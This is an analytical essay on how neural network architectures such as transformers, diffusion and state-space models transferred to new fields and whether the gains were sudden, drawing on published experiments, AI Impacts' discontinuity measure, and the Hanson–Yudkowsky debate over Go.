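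The transformer also consists mostly of matrix multiplications, and it can process a whole sequence at once. Capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to handle rotated objects better than convolution does, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the specialised chips. Developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years, so manufacturers design for networks that already have many users. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware.

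*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) extends the argument to language models and suggests that chips optimised for transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion. But a text diffusion model can itself be a transformer, as LLaDA is. Local attention is a clearer example. When researchers tried it on photographs in 2019, it needed fewer operations than convolution but ran more slowly.

The remaining explanation is that people concentrate their effort on the leading design. Once a design leads in one field, thousands of people improve its software and training methods, and anyone who takes it into another field can use those improvements without redoing the work. If this is the main reason for the transformer's success, older designs should catch up when they get the same attention. Convolutional networks did so on photographs in 2022 and 2023.

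### The frozen language model

A bolder version of the token explanation is that a transformer trained on text learns ways of processing sequences that work for any kind of data. Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) tested this idea with the language model GPT-2 in *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*. They froze its attention layers and the small networks between them, and trained only the parts that read the input, produce the answer, mark positions and rescale values between steps. For small photographs, that meant training about 107,000 of 124 million weights, or 0.086%.

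This tests weight transfer rather than architecture transfer, because GPT-2's frozen weights, learned from text, had to do nearly all the work.

The seven tasks included recalling strings of bits, comparing two strings bit by bit, and working out nested instructions such as "the largest of 4, 3 and the smallest of 2 and 3". Others were labelling images and assigning each protein to one of 1,195 folds. The table shows the share of correct answers.

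| Task | Frozen language model | Transformer trained in full | LSTM trained in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling bits | 100% | 100% | 60.9% |
| Comparing bits | 100% | 100% | 50.1% |
| Nested instructions | 38.4% | 38% | 17.1% |
| Handwritten digits | 98.0% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| Photographs, in patches | 72.1% | 70.3% | 73.6% |
| Photographs, pixel by pixel | 38.6% | 42% | 11.7% |
| Protein folds | 12.7% | 9% | 12% |

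Lu and colleagues concluded that the frozen model performed about as well as a fully trained one, but the comparison was uneven. The frozen model that scored 72.1% on photographs had 36 layers, while the fully trained one had 3 because larger networks were hard to train on such small datasets. Three of the seven figures for fully trained models came from other papers.

Their control experiments also suggest that language was only part of the reason. A frozen transformer with random weights scored 34.3% on the nested instructions. When the team matched the average and spread of the random weights in each layer to GPT-2's, the score rose to 37.4%, close to GPT-2's 38.4%. But on photographs, the same change lowered the score from 61.7% to 56.5%, while a GPT-2 of the same size scored 68.2%.

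One control, a frozen random LSTM with added shortcut connections and position vectors, comes closer to testing the architecture. It scored 43.5% on photographs split into patches, compared with 61.7% for the random transformer, but did slightly better than the transformer on handwritten digits. Since neither network had learned anything from text, the large gap on photographs must come from the design or the training settings.

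### What survived the reply

Four months later, *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* (Rothermel, Li and colleagues, 2021) traced the main result to a single setting, the learning rate, which determines how far each training step shifts the weights. If it is too high, training becomes unstable, and if it is too low, the network hardly learns. Lu and colleagues had used a rate of 0.001 on every task except proteins. Rothermel and colleagues reran four tasks with rates from 0.000001 to 0.01, used separate data to choose the best rate for each method, and repeated every run three times.

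| Weights | Nested instructions | Handwritten digits | Photographs, in patches | Photographs, pixel by pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random | 38.9% | 98.0% | 61.8% | 44.2% |
| Frozen, from language | 46.1% | 98.5% | 66.3% | 54.7% |
| All trained, random start | 57.6% | 98.7% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| All trained, starting from language | 56.3% | 99.0% | 77.7% | 67.8% |

Full training scored highest on all four tasks. On photographs read pixel by pixel, a learning rate of 0.001 was just below the point where full training collapsed, so any lower rate would have reversed the original conclusion. Lu and colleagues got 32.9% accuracy when they trained all of GPT-2's weights on photographs split into patches, while Rothermel and colleagues got 77.7%. Rothermel's group also found two faults in the software for the nested instructions. It cut every problem off after 512 tokens, although some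 had 2,000, and it left out the closing brackets, so the long problems were impossible to solve.

The results still support a weaker claim, that training on text apparently gives the network something useful for other data, though not enough to replace training on that data. With frozen weights, GPT-2 did better than a network with random weights on all four tasks. With full training, starting from GPT-2 clearly helped on photographs processed pixel by pixel and helped slightly on digits, but made little difference on the other two tasks.

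The protein result remains unresolved because Rothermel and colleagues did not rerun that task. It was also the only task for which Lu and colleagues had adjusted the learning rate, and the LSTM did nearly as well on it. The conference version, *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2022), repeats the original claim with one run per result and does not mention the reply.

### Time series

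A time series is a set of measurements in order, such as hourly electricity use, and seems an obvious job for a design made to process sequences. By 2022 several transformers for long-range forecasting had appeared at leading conferences, and one had won a best-paper award. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, compared five of them with what they called "embarrassingly simple" models. The simplest is a single multiplication:

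x̂ = W x

Here x is a list of the last L values, x̂ is the forecast for the next T values, and W is a table of T × L learned weights. Forecasting 96 hours from the previous 336 takes 32,256 weights. If a row of W has a 1 for the same hour on the last known day and zeros elsewhere, its forecast repeats the value from that hour.

Zeng and colleagues reported that their linear models beat the best transformer on all nine datasets, often with errors 20% to 50% lower. For electricity use 96 hours ahead, a linear model's average squared error was 0.140, compared with 0.193 for the best transformer. On exchange rates, even repeating the last known value gave about 45% less error than the best transformer.

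"Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?" attributes transformers' poor forecasting results to self-attention's weak grasp of order, which position information only partly repairs. It argues that a sentence keeps much of its meaning when a few words change places, but a time series carries nearly all its information in its order. A single electricity reading also means little on its own, unlike a word. The paper suggests that earlier tests may have favored transformers, because they compared transformers that predicted all future values at once with rivals that predicted one step at a time and built each prediction on their earlier errors.

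Later researchers first changed the tokens. PatchTST (2023) groups consecutive measurements into patches, much as the image transformer groups pixels. It outperformed the earlier transformers but did not settle the dispute. According to *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026), a linear model called FITS, with only 10,000 to 50,000 weights, matched PatchTST on the standard tests.

Changing the training data had a bigger effect. Developers now train one model on millions of series and apply it to datasets it has never seen. Meyer, Sole and colleagues, who work at a forecasting company, write in *$t_0$* (2026) that the best of these models beat methods tuned to each dataset. On GIFT-Eval, a collection of 97 tests, a score of 1 matches the error of repeating the previous season's values, and lower is better. DLinear, Zeng's decomposition-based linear model, scores 0.846, according to *Chronicle*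 (2026). Meyer and colleagues' t0-beta scores 0.474, within 4% of the best model of this kind. In October, *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) ranked Google's TimesFM 3.0 first on at least five of eight kinds of series in every test collection.

Most of these models are transformers, but attention is probably not the main reason for the gain. In *Revisiting the Generic Transformer*, Wen, Gifford and colleagues (2026) trained a standard transformer on about 230 billion real measurements plus artificial series. They found no statistically significant difference between it and more elaborate leading models. Adding variety to the training data helped more than enlarging the network, although the most varied collection overlapped with 23 of the 97 tests. Giving the model a longer history also helped, whereas most of the transformers that Zeng and colleagues tested had gained nothing from one.

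Other designs benefit from such training too. TiRex, a strong competitor, uses a modern form of the LSTM. *Super-Linear* (2025) combines several linear models, trained in advance on many datasets, and competes with larger transformers with only 2.5 million weights. So the time-series record supports the data explanation much better than the idea that attention has some special power.

Some researchers still doubt that transformers are good at forecasting. *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?* (2025) lists many negative results and identifies theoretical limits of transformers compared with linear forecasters. Its theory covers series in which each value is a weighted sum of earlier values plus noise. A linear forecaster has the right form for such series, so the result is weaker evidence about other series, such as electricity use over a holiday.

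### Tables of data

Much of the data in business and medicine comes in tables, with a row for each customer or patient and columns for quantities such as age and income. The usual tool for such data is a set of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether income is above 30,000, and each new tree corrects errors left by the previous ones.

In 2022 Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux compared tree methods with neural networks on 45 datasets, mostly with about 10,000 training rows. The trees did better, even against transformers that treated columns as tokens, so being able to split the data into tokens was not enough for transformers to win. The researchers found that neural networks tended to produce overly smooth predictions, while real tables often contain abrupt thresholds, and that useless columns hurt some networks badly. Trees also benefited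 from assuming that each column means something by itself. When the researchers replaced the columns with random mixtures of all the columns, the networks overtook the trees.

TabPFN, a transformer, reversed the order on small tables. Noah Hollmann, Samuel Müller and colleagues described its current form in *Nature* in January 2025. It treats each cell as a token and applies attention along the rows and columns in turn. The team trained it on more than 100 million artificial tables. Given a table of examples together with new rows, it predicts the missing answers without further training. On tables with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning.

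This fits the prediction that general designs win when data are plentiful, but the team had to manufacture the data. They generated the tables from random chains of cause and effect that reflect their beliefs about how real tables arise, so human knowledge entered through the training examples instead of the network's design. SimpleFold similarly got much of its knowledge of proteins from AlphaFold's predictions. Sutton's contrast between built-in knowledge and learning is less sharp when people design the training examples.

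### Predicting the effects of genes

Biologists would like to predict how a cell changes when they switch genes on or off, because there are too many combinations to test in the laboratory. Several groups built transformers that treat genes roughly as words and cells as sentences, and trained them on millions of cells. In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested five of these models and two other neural networks against very simple methods.

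One test was to predict the effect of switching on two genes at once. The simple method adds the effects of each gene alone. If one gene raises the activity of a third by 0.4 on a logarithmic scale and the other raises it by 0.3, the prediction for both is 0.7. This method can't predict that two genes will reinforce or block each other, yet every neural network had a larger error. For genes that were not switched on or off in the training data, no neural network consistently beat a simple linear model or even a prediction based on the average effect of the other genes.

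These models had tokens and a great deal of data, so neither condition guarantees success. But most of the data came from unaltered cells, which may tell a network little about what would happen if someone changed one of their genes. Examples of altered cells were much scarcer. So the data explanation only works if it means relevant data, which makes it harder to apply in advance. This failure may be temporary, since the title of the 2025 paper includes the words "not yet" and the failures on time series and tables didn't last.

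### From control theory to language

State-space models made a partial transfer. Engineers have used them since the 1960s to track systems such as spacecraft from a stream of measurements. The model keeps a memory h, which it updates from each new input x and uses to produce an output y:

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ

yₜ = C hₜ

Suppose A is 0.5 and B and C are 1. The inputs 1, 2 and 0 then give the outputs 1, 2.5 and 1.25. The last output is also 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 0, a weighted sum of all the inputs. A computer can therefore calculate all the outputs at once during training, which avoids the main drawback of recurrent networks.

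In 2021 Albert Gu, Karan Goel and Christopher Ré used this idea in a network called S4. It could trace a path through an image presented as a sequence of 16,384 pixels, a test that earlier designs had failed. Language was harder, because S4 applies the same rule to every word. In December 2023 Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba, in which the input determines what the memory keeps. They reported that a version with 3 billion weights matched transformers twice its size.

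Mamba, a state-space model, has a fixed-size memory, while a transformer can attend to any earlier word directly. In 2024 a team led by NVIDIA researchers compared models with 8 billion weights. Pure state-space models matched the transformer on many tests but did worse when they had to copy text or learn from examples in the prompt. A mixed network, mostly state-space layers with a few attention layers, beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by 2.65 points on average.

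The history also partly supports Hooker's argument. Mamba's flexible memory ruled out the weighted-sum shortcut, so Gu and Dao had to write special code for graphics chips. In 2024 they rearranged the core calculation into matrix multiplications, which made it two to eight times faster. Because redesign can make an architecture suit the chips better, its initial fit with the hardware doesn't fully determine whether it succeeds.

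### Improvements that did not carry over

In 2021, the most widely used transformers still differed only slightly from the 2017 design, though one might expect much more improvement if effort explains the transformer's success. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) investigated why by testing more than 40 versions of the transformer with the same code and mostly the same settings. Most did not meaningfully improve performance. The changes that helped were mainly ones that were small, that added weights or slowed the network, or that researchers had first developed in the same software.

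To check for errors in their own versions of the techniques, Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 of them to review the code, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct. They also tried 25 configurations of one design, the Universal Transformer. Only two did better than the first attempt, and neither matched the standard transformer. The team concluded that changes to the transformer often fail to carry over to other software and tasks. All their tasks involved language, so moving between them was a much smaller step than moving from translation to proteins.

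Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes in models with 1.2 billion weights. Six appeared to help, but only two still did after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. One of those two failed to train in each of three attempts with 3 billion weights.

Both teams kept the training settings fixed, which probably favours the standard design, since researchers had developed such settings for networks like it. Narang and colleagues argue that a really useful change shouldn't depend on careful tuning. Either way, researchers seem to have put most of their effort into training methods, data and software, and to have made few lasting changes to the architecture. A rival design that hasn't had similar work put into its training methods, data and software may look worse than it is.

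### The missing denominator

Nobody knows how many architecture transfers people have tried. Łukasz Kaiser's 2017 finding that pure attention didn't work on images survives as one line on a slide. Most failures probably leave even less of a record, because researchers have little to gain from writing them up. They also can't easily tell a bad idea from a bad attempt. In the frozen-transformer work, for example, one learning rate changed the results.

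The distortion can be large. Suppose researchers try 200 transfers and 20 succeed, a rate of 10%. If they publish 18 of the successes but only 18 of the 180 failures, the success rate among published attempts is 50%. Someone who hears only about the famous cases will think the rate is even higher.

The published failures don't correct this, because they are also a selected group. Zeng and colleagues attracted attention by contradicting prominent papers, as did Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues. A transfer that nobody expected to work, and that didn't, is unlikely to be published. The 2026 test of modifications is unusual because the number of changes tested is known. Every change had come with a claimed gain, but only 2 of the 19 passed the strict test at the smaller size. This figure can't serve as the success rate for transfers, because Zhao and colleagues chose the changes by hand and tested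 changes within the transformer, not moves to a new field.

A fair count would have to start with a list of attempts drawn up before anyone knew the results. For example, researchers could take every new architecture presented at the main conferences in a given year and pair each one with every field on a fixed list. If nobody had tried a pairing, they would have to test it or record it as untried. Including only architectures that later became famous would bring back the same bias.

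Researchers would also need a rule for success, such as beating the best specialised method on several datasets, with equal tuning and repeated runs. To credit the architecture with any improvement, they would have to train the older design on the same data as well. The choice of measure can decide the outcome. One change that Zhao and colleagues tested raised the error in predicting text by only 2.4%, but cut average accuracy on 12 practical tests by 16 percentage points.

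Every result would need a date, because time series and tables would have counted as failures in 2022 but as at least partial successes in 2026. The fairest figure would be the share of all attempted transfers that had succeeded one, three and five years after the first attempt.

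## Were the gains sudden when measured against earlier progress?

Researchers measured the successful transfers in different units, from the percentage of photographs labelled correctly to metres of error on a weather map. To compare the gains, they can convert each one into years of earlier progress, but the result depends heavily on which earlier period they choose.

### Jumps measured in years

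AI Impacts developed its measure to help judge whether AI is likely to advance abruptly. It applied it to 38 historical trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. For each new data point, the researchers worked out how long the old rate of progress would have taken to reach the new value, and subtracted the time that had actually passed:

jump in years = (new value − last value) / old rate per year − years since the last value

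Suppose a technology measured 600 units five years ago, had been gaining 2 units a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, but took only five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. It calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation would have reached the new value.

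*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, 39 of them large, across 20 of the 38 trends studied. The jumps came from 63 events. Ten events caused jumps that were both large and robust, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons. Five more caused robust moderate jumps. The other 48 departed from trends that were too short, noisy or irregular for the departure to mean much.

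AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the share with a large, robust one, 32%, is at best an upper limit on how common they are in general. The historical data are also unreliable in places, and the size of a jump depends on the shape assumed for the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a Victorian steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was some 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes are assumed to grow exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if one extends the accelerating curve that British warships had actually followed. Grace expected many small errors in the data, but would have been surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the robust events.

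Only two of the trends came from AI: the rating of the best chess program and the lowest error rate in the ImageNet contest. Neither jumped ten years ahead of its earlier rate of progress. The ImageNet error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, then to 16.4% in 2012, when a convolutional network called AlexNet won. At the earlier rate of 2.4 points a year, that last drop of 9.4 points would have taken 3.9 years. It took one year, so the jump was about 3 years.

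AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives two other estimates. The jump equaled 4 years of earlier progress if the logarithm of the error rate follows a straight line, and 6 years if the reciprocal of the error rate does. Both assumptions are more plausible than a straight line for the error rate itself, since removing one percentage point of error is harder when few errors remain. There were only two earlier contests, too few to tell which assumption is right.

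### The transfers compared

The table gives rough figures for the transfers, using the same calculation, and includes AlexNet for comparison. The protein structure score is the best median in the contest's hardest category. For generated images, a lower FID is better.

| Field and year | Earlier and new results | Earlier rate | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012 (AlexNet) | Error rate from 25.8% to 16.4% | 2.4 points a year | 3 to 6 |
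| Image recognition, 2020 (image transformer) | Accuracy from about 88.5% to 88.55%, with a half to a quarter of a ResNet's compute | Compute needed halved every 9 to 15 months | None in accuracy, at most about 2.6 in compute |
| Protein structure, 2020 (AlphaFold 2) | Score from 58.9 to 87 | 2 to 9.5 points a year | 1 to 12 |
| Code, 2021 (Codex) | Problems solved from 0% (a general GPT model of the same size) to 28.8% | Unknown, because the test was new | Unknown |
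| Image generation, 2020 (diffusion) | FID on tiny photographs from 3.26 to 3.17 | Best rival had improved from 21.7 to 3.26 in about a year | None |
| Weather, 2022 (Pangu-Weather) | Error in Z500 at five days from 34 to 30 metres | About one day of forecast range per decade | About 4 |

The image transformer barely raised the accuracy record, so any jump was in the compute needed. Anson Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, cite two estimates of how fast better methods had been reducing the compute needed to recognise images. By one estimate, the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months. By the other, it fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which means it halved about every 15 months. Cutting compute to a half or a quarter would take 9 to 18 months at the faster rate and 15 to 31 months at the slower one. These figures are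 upper limits, because they don't subtract the time since the ResNets appeared.

Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet estimated in 2015 that weather forecasts had been gaining about one day of useful range per decade. Five days ahead, the error of Europe's leading simulation grows by very roughly 10 metres per day. Pangu-Weather's advantage of 4 metres was therefore equivalent to about ten hours of range, or four years of progress at the earlier rate. That is a sizeable gain, although early tests made such networks look better than they were.

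Diffusion improved quickly, but so did its rivals, and it only just overtook them. It is unclear whether Codex was the largest jump of all or an ordinary step, because there are no scores from earlier years to show a trend. Only protein structure may reach the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a moderate jump, depending on the choice of baseline.

### Protein structure with different baselines

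Between 2018 and 2020, the best median score in the hardest category of the protein contest rose by 28.1 points.

| Earlier progress used as the baseline | Points a year | Years ahead in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly flat decade before 2012, assuming a rise of 0.2 points a year | 0.2 | About 139 |
| Average from 2006 to 2018 | 2.0 | About 12 |
| Faster progress from 2012 to 2016 | About 5.3 | About 3 |
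| Progress from 2016 to 2018, including AlphaFold 1 | 9.5 | About 1 |

The first row uses an invented rate because Mohammed AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold @ CASP13* describes the decade before 2012 only as "almost absolute stagnation", and a rate of exactly zero would make the jump infinite. *Combining cysteine scanning with chemical labeling to map protein-protein interactions* gives the score of about 35 for 2006 used in the second row, in a short history of the contest. The third row uses a usual gain of about 10.5 points every two years, based on AlQuraishi's estimate that the rise from about 40 to 58.9 in 2018 was 1.8 times the usual gain per contest. The figures mix averages with medians, and the proteins change from one contest to the next, so only the rough sizes are meaningful.

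AlphaFold 2 predicted the overall shape of proteins two years earlier than one specialist, AlQuraishi, had projected, and the fine details about eight years earlier. He recalled in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that he had expected a typical error of 4 ångströms in the position of the main chain by 2022. AlphaFold 2's error was 1.6 ångströms in 2020. He compared this to reaching the ImageNet accuracy of 2020 in 2012, and called AlexNet's advance "incremental" beside it.

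The flat decade is a poor baseline for 2020 because progress had already resumed, though specialists disagree about when. AlQuraishi saw the first signs in 2014. But the contest's organisers, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019), wrote in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* that most of the recent contests before 2018 had shown very limited overall improvement in the accuracy of the main chain.

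Programs had improved earlier at an intermediate task, predicting which amino acids touch. For many years, only about 20% of their most confident predictions were right. That figure reached 47% in 2016, mainly through better statistics, and 70% in 2018, through deep networks. A forecaster who followed these results would have had more warning than one who followed only the finished structures.

The contest's timetable also makes progress look more abrupt. According to the blog post *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13*, laboratories keep their methods secret before the contest, so researchers learn how much others have improved only once every two years. DeepMind may have improved gradually even though outsiders saw one large step.

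The departure from the old trend in 2020 came almost entirely from one laboratory, and the rest of the field stayed much closer to it. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, report that other groups had overtaken AlphaFold 1 by 2020, and that fully automatic programs matched the best results of 2018. AlQuraishi thought the runner-up in 2020 was about where he had expected the field to be.

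*Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, an essay by a researcher who joined the field in 2017, argues that the breakthrough "owed much to a decade of slow, unglamorous progress". That progress explains how the breakthrough became possible, but scores still rose more than usual.

After a jump, progress often continues at a new, faster rate. Grace found that the rate changed sharply in 15 of the 38 historical trends, and that in 14 of these a change coincided with a jump. The protein scores can't show whether progress sped up after the jump, because they had almost reached their maximum. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* reports a small gain for single proteins between 2020 and 2022 and almost none by 2024.

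### The transformer against the LSTM

For language models, researchers have measured the transformer's advantage as a compute-equivalent gain, the number of times more compute an older method would need to match it. If better methods normally halve the compute needed every T months, a gain of G is worth

T × log₂(G) months

Ho and colleagues estimated both numbers from published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on the same collections of Wikipedia and newspaper text. They fitted a formula that predicts each model's error from its number of weights, the amount of training text and its publication year. Better methods halved the compute needed about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

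To isolate the transformer's effect, the team added a common factor to the formula, multiplying the error of all 103 transformers. The transformers' errors came out 4.6% lower than those of other networks with the same resources. Error falls so slowly as compute grows that an older network would need 7.2 times the compute to make up the difference. By the formula above, that is 24 months of progress, so Ho and colleagues equate the transformer with nearly two years of algorithmic progress.

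The size of the gain is very uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from 3.3 to 45.7, or about 14 months to almost four years of progress at the same halving time. That halving time is estimated from the whole period, so it already includes the transformer's effect, whereas AI Impacts uses only progress before the event. When Ho and colleagues excluded transformers, they got a halving time of 8.8 months, but the estimate was too noisy to be useful.

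For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained new networks instead of comparing results from old papers. They trained transformers and LSTMs on the same web text, split into tokens the same way, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million weights and the LSTMs had up to 20.5 million, so all were far smaller than GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

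The team found that the transformer's advantage depended on how good a model one wants. The table gives the error in predicting the next token, minus the 1.9 that the team estimated no model could remove. The last column converts the gains into time, using Ho and colleagues' halving time of 8.4 months.

| Point of comparison | Compute-equivalent gain | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Error of 3.4 | 7.9 | 2.1 |
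| Error of 2.5 | 29 | 3.4 |
| Compute typical of 2017 (extrapolated) | About 77 | 4.4 |

The advantage grows because the transformer's error falls faster as compute increases. For both designs, the removable error follows a power law:

error = A × C^(−α)

Here C is the compute and A is a constant. The exponent α was 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. When the two errors are set equal, the transformer's gain grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute. Each tenfold increase in that compute therefore nearly doubles the gain. A transformer built to resemble the 2017 design had an exponent of 0.089, so the later improvements the team tested added little to this effect.

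The figure of 77 is an extrapolation, and a small error in an exponent grows quickly when extrapolated this far. The team also estimated a combined gain of 3,360 from all the improvements it considered, at 2023 compute budgets. Changing the difference between the exponents by a quarter moved that estimate down to 485 or up to 35,860, even with the curves fixed at a point within the measured range. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, since researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap.

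### An advantage that small tests miss

Researchers usually try new ideas on small models because large ones are expensive, but a single small test can't show whether a method's gain will grow with size. Suppose two new methods both give a gain of 1.5 in a test that uses 10^16 operations. If the first method's gain stays the same at every size and the second's grows as the transformer's did, the second's will be about 70 at 10^22 operations.

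An architecture whose advantage grows with scale can do worse than its rivals at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues' curves for the LSTM and the transformer, if extended backwards, cross at around 10^13 operations, below which the LSTM would be better. This is far outside the measured range, but Ho and colleagues also note that LSTMs and convolutional networks can be more efficient than transformers at small scale. In early results, the image transformer likewise did worse than ResNets when trained on a million photographs and better when trained on hundreds of millions.

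Researchers can avoid this problem by testing each method at several sizes and comparing how quickly performance improves with size, rather than comparing performance at one size. These tests cost more, and someone must be willing to fund them before knowing whether the method works. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a shortage of compute would make such methods harder to discover as well as to use.

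The rate at which methods improve also becomes harder to measure. In one of the team's examples, developers train the same transformer design with more compute every year. Their methods seem to improve by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with a simpler transformer. Since the design never changes, the 63% comes entirely from choosing the LSTM as the baseline.

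### The dispute over Go

The same baseline problem affects an argument about the board game Go. Players place stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, so a position resembles a small picture, and predicting an expert's next move resembles labelling that picture. Ilya Sutskever and Vinod Nair had tried this with small convolutional networks in 2008. In December 2014, two groups reported results with deeper convolutional networks, like those that had succeeded in image recognition. One network, by Chris Maddison, Aja Huang, Sutskever and David Silver, predicted 55% of expert moves. Without looking ahead, it won 97% of its games against GNU Go, a traditional program.

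DeepMind's AlphaGo combined a similar network with a second one that estimated who was winning and a search through possible continuations. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016. DeepMind reported that a single-machine version won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, one of the best rival programs, even after giving it a head start of four stones. Four stones correspond to about four ranks, and Go programs had previously improved by roughly one rank a year, so AlphaGo was more than four years ahead of the earlier trend.

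The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had been arguing since 2008 about whether AI could leap far ahead in a short time. Yudkowsky saw the Go results as support for his view that it could. He was especially struck by AlphaGo Zero, a simpler 2017 version that learned only by playing against itself. After three days of training, it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. He argued that a few fairly simple and mostly familiar techniques had broken a long trend and quickly surpassed human ability, without a slow accumulation of specialised parts.

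Hanson replied that Go is one narrow task. He argued that in any field of research, a few advances matter much more than the rest, and a single team can sometimes make a large one, but a comparable leap in general ability would require many such advances at once. He also noted that citations are distributed about as unequally in one research field as in another, and saw no sign that progress in AI is lumpier than progress elsewhere.

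Hanson and Yudkowsky both accept that AlphaGo did unusually well and that most of its components already existed. They disagree about what one success in Go implies for AI in general. AI Impacts' chess and ImageNet data show no jumps, which slightly favours Hanson, but these are only two trends, and neither covers Go. The 2014 network also makes AlphaGo look less sudden. That doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who argued that familiar parts can be enough.

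Money and hardware also complicate the comparison. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips, far more than earlier Go programs normally had, so part of the jump in performance may come from higher spending. Grace mentions the same possibility for nuclear weapons, on which the United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

### Jumps created by the measure

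A test can also show a jump when the underlying skill improved steadily. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks that small language models fail and larger ones can do, and called such abilities emergent. A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these abilities appear suddenly because of how researchers score them. Suppose a model chooses each token correctly with probability p, and an answer counts only if all L of its tokens are right. If the tokens are independent, the chance of a correct answer is

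p^L

A score can jump suddenly even when the underlying skill improves steadily. If a model has to get all ten tokens of an answer right, and gets each one right with independent probability p, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 lifts the score from 0.1% to 2.8%. Raising p by the same amount again, to 0.9, lifts it to 35%.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities in BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a nearly correct answer. When they scored arithmetic by how many symbols were wrong, the models improved smoothly with size. The researchers also made abilities seem to emerge suddenly in image networks by scoring them strictly enough.

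GPT-3 models' gains on three-digit addition, for example, look much less sudden when measured per digit. Treating each answer as three independent digits turns the success rates of under 1%, 8% and 80% into per-digit rates of under 22%, 43% and 93%, which is still a large improvement.

Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged in 2022 that all-or-nothing scores can hide gradual gains. They and others defend such scores because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. A smooth score is better for seeing an ability coming, but the point at which the model becomes useful is easier to judge from a strict score.

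This argument applies more to code than to the other transfers, because a program has to pass every test. If writing a function took 20 independent choices, a model that made each one correctly 75% of the time would succeed in 0.3% of attempts, and a model that made each one correctly 94% of the time would succeed in 29%, about the same as Codex. So the rise from 0% to 28.8% exaggerates the change in skill, although training on code clearly improved the model.

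The argument is weak for the other fields. The main protein score gives partial credit for each amino acid, and AlphaFold 2 was also far ahead on average distance. FID and weather errors vary continuously. In image recognition, each label is right or wrong, but it is a single decision rather than a long chain, and the final score averages thousands of labels.

Records can hide gradual progress in another way. In 1919 a converted bomber made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. AI Impacts counts this as a jump of 351 years in how fast a military load could cross the ocean. As Grace explains, aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but their speed could not affect the transatlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles. By then they were much faster than ships. Anyone who had followed the speed and range of aeroplanes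 could have seen the change coming.

Neural networks' gains in weather forecasting also look sudden on a chart of the best available forecast, where the networks first appear in November 2022, when they overtook Europe's leading simulation. A chart of the networks' own scores would have started in 2018 and shown one of them ahead of the main American model by February 2022.

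## Who foresaw the transfers, and how well?

A person can foresee four separate things about a transfer: that someone will try it, that it will work, when it will work, and how large the gain will be. The table sorts dated statements from the cases by which of the four they address and by who made them. An empty cell means no record is known.

| | Inventors of the design | Other machine-learning researchers | Specialists in the receiving field |
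|---|---|---|---|
| Someone will try it | Transformer for images, audio and video (2017); diffusion for other kinds of data (2020) | Language models for completing code (2019); captions to steer diffusion (2021) | Weather forecasts by network alone, one project among many (2021) |
| It will work | Diffusion might suit art and music (2020) | Code completion might work well (2019); full attention impossible on larger images (2019) | Doubtful for weather (2018, 2021) |
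| When | | | Overall protein shapes by 2022 (reached in 2020) |
| By how much | | | Protein score of about 85 (reached two years early) |

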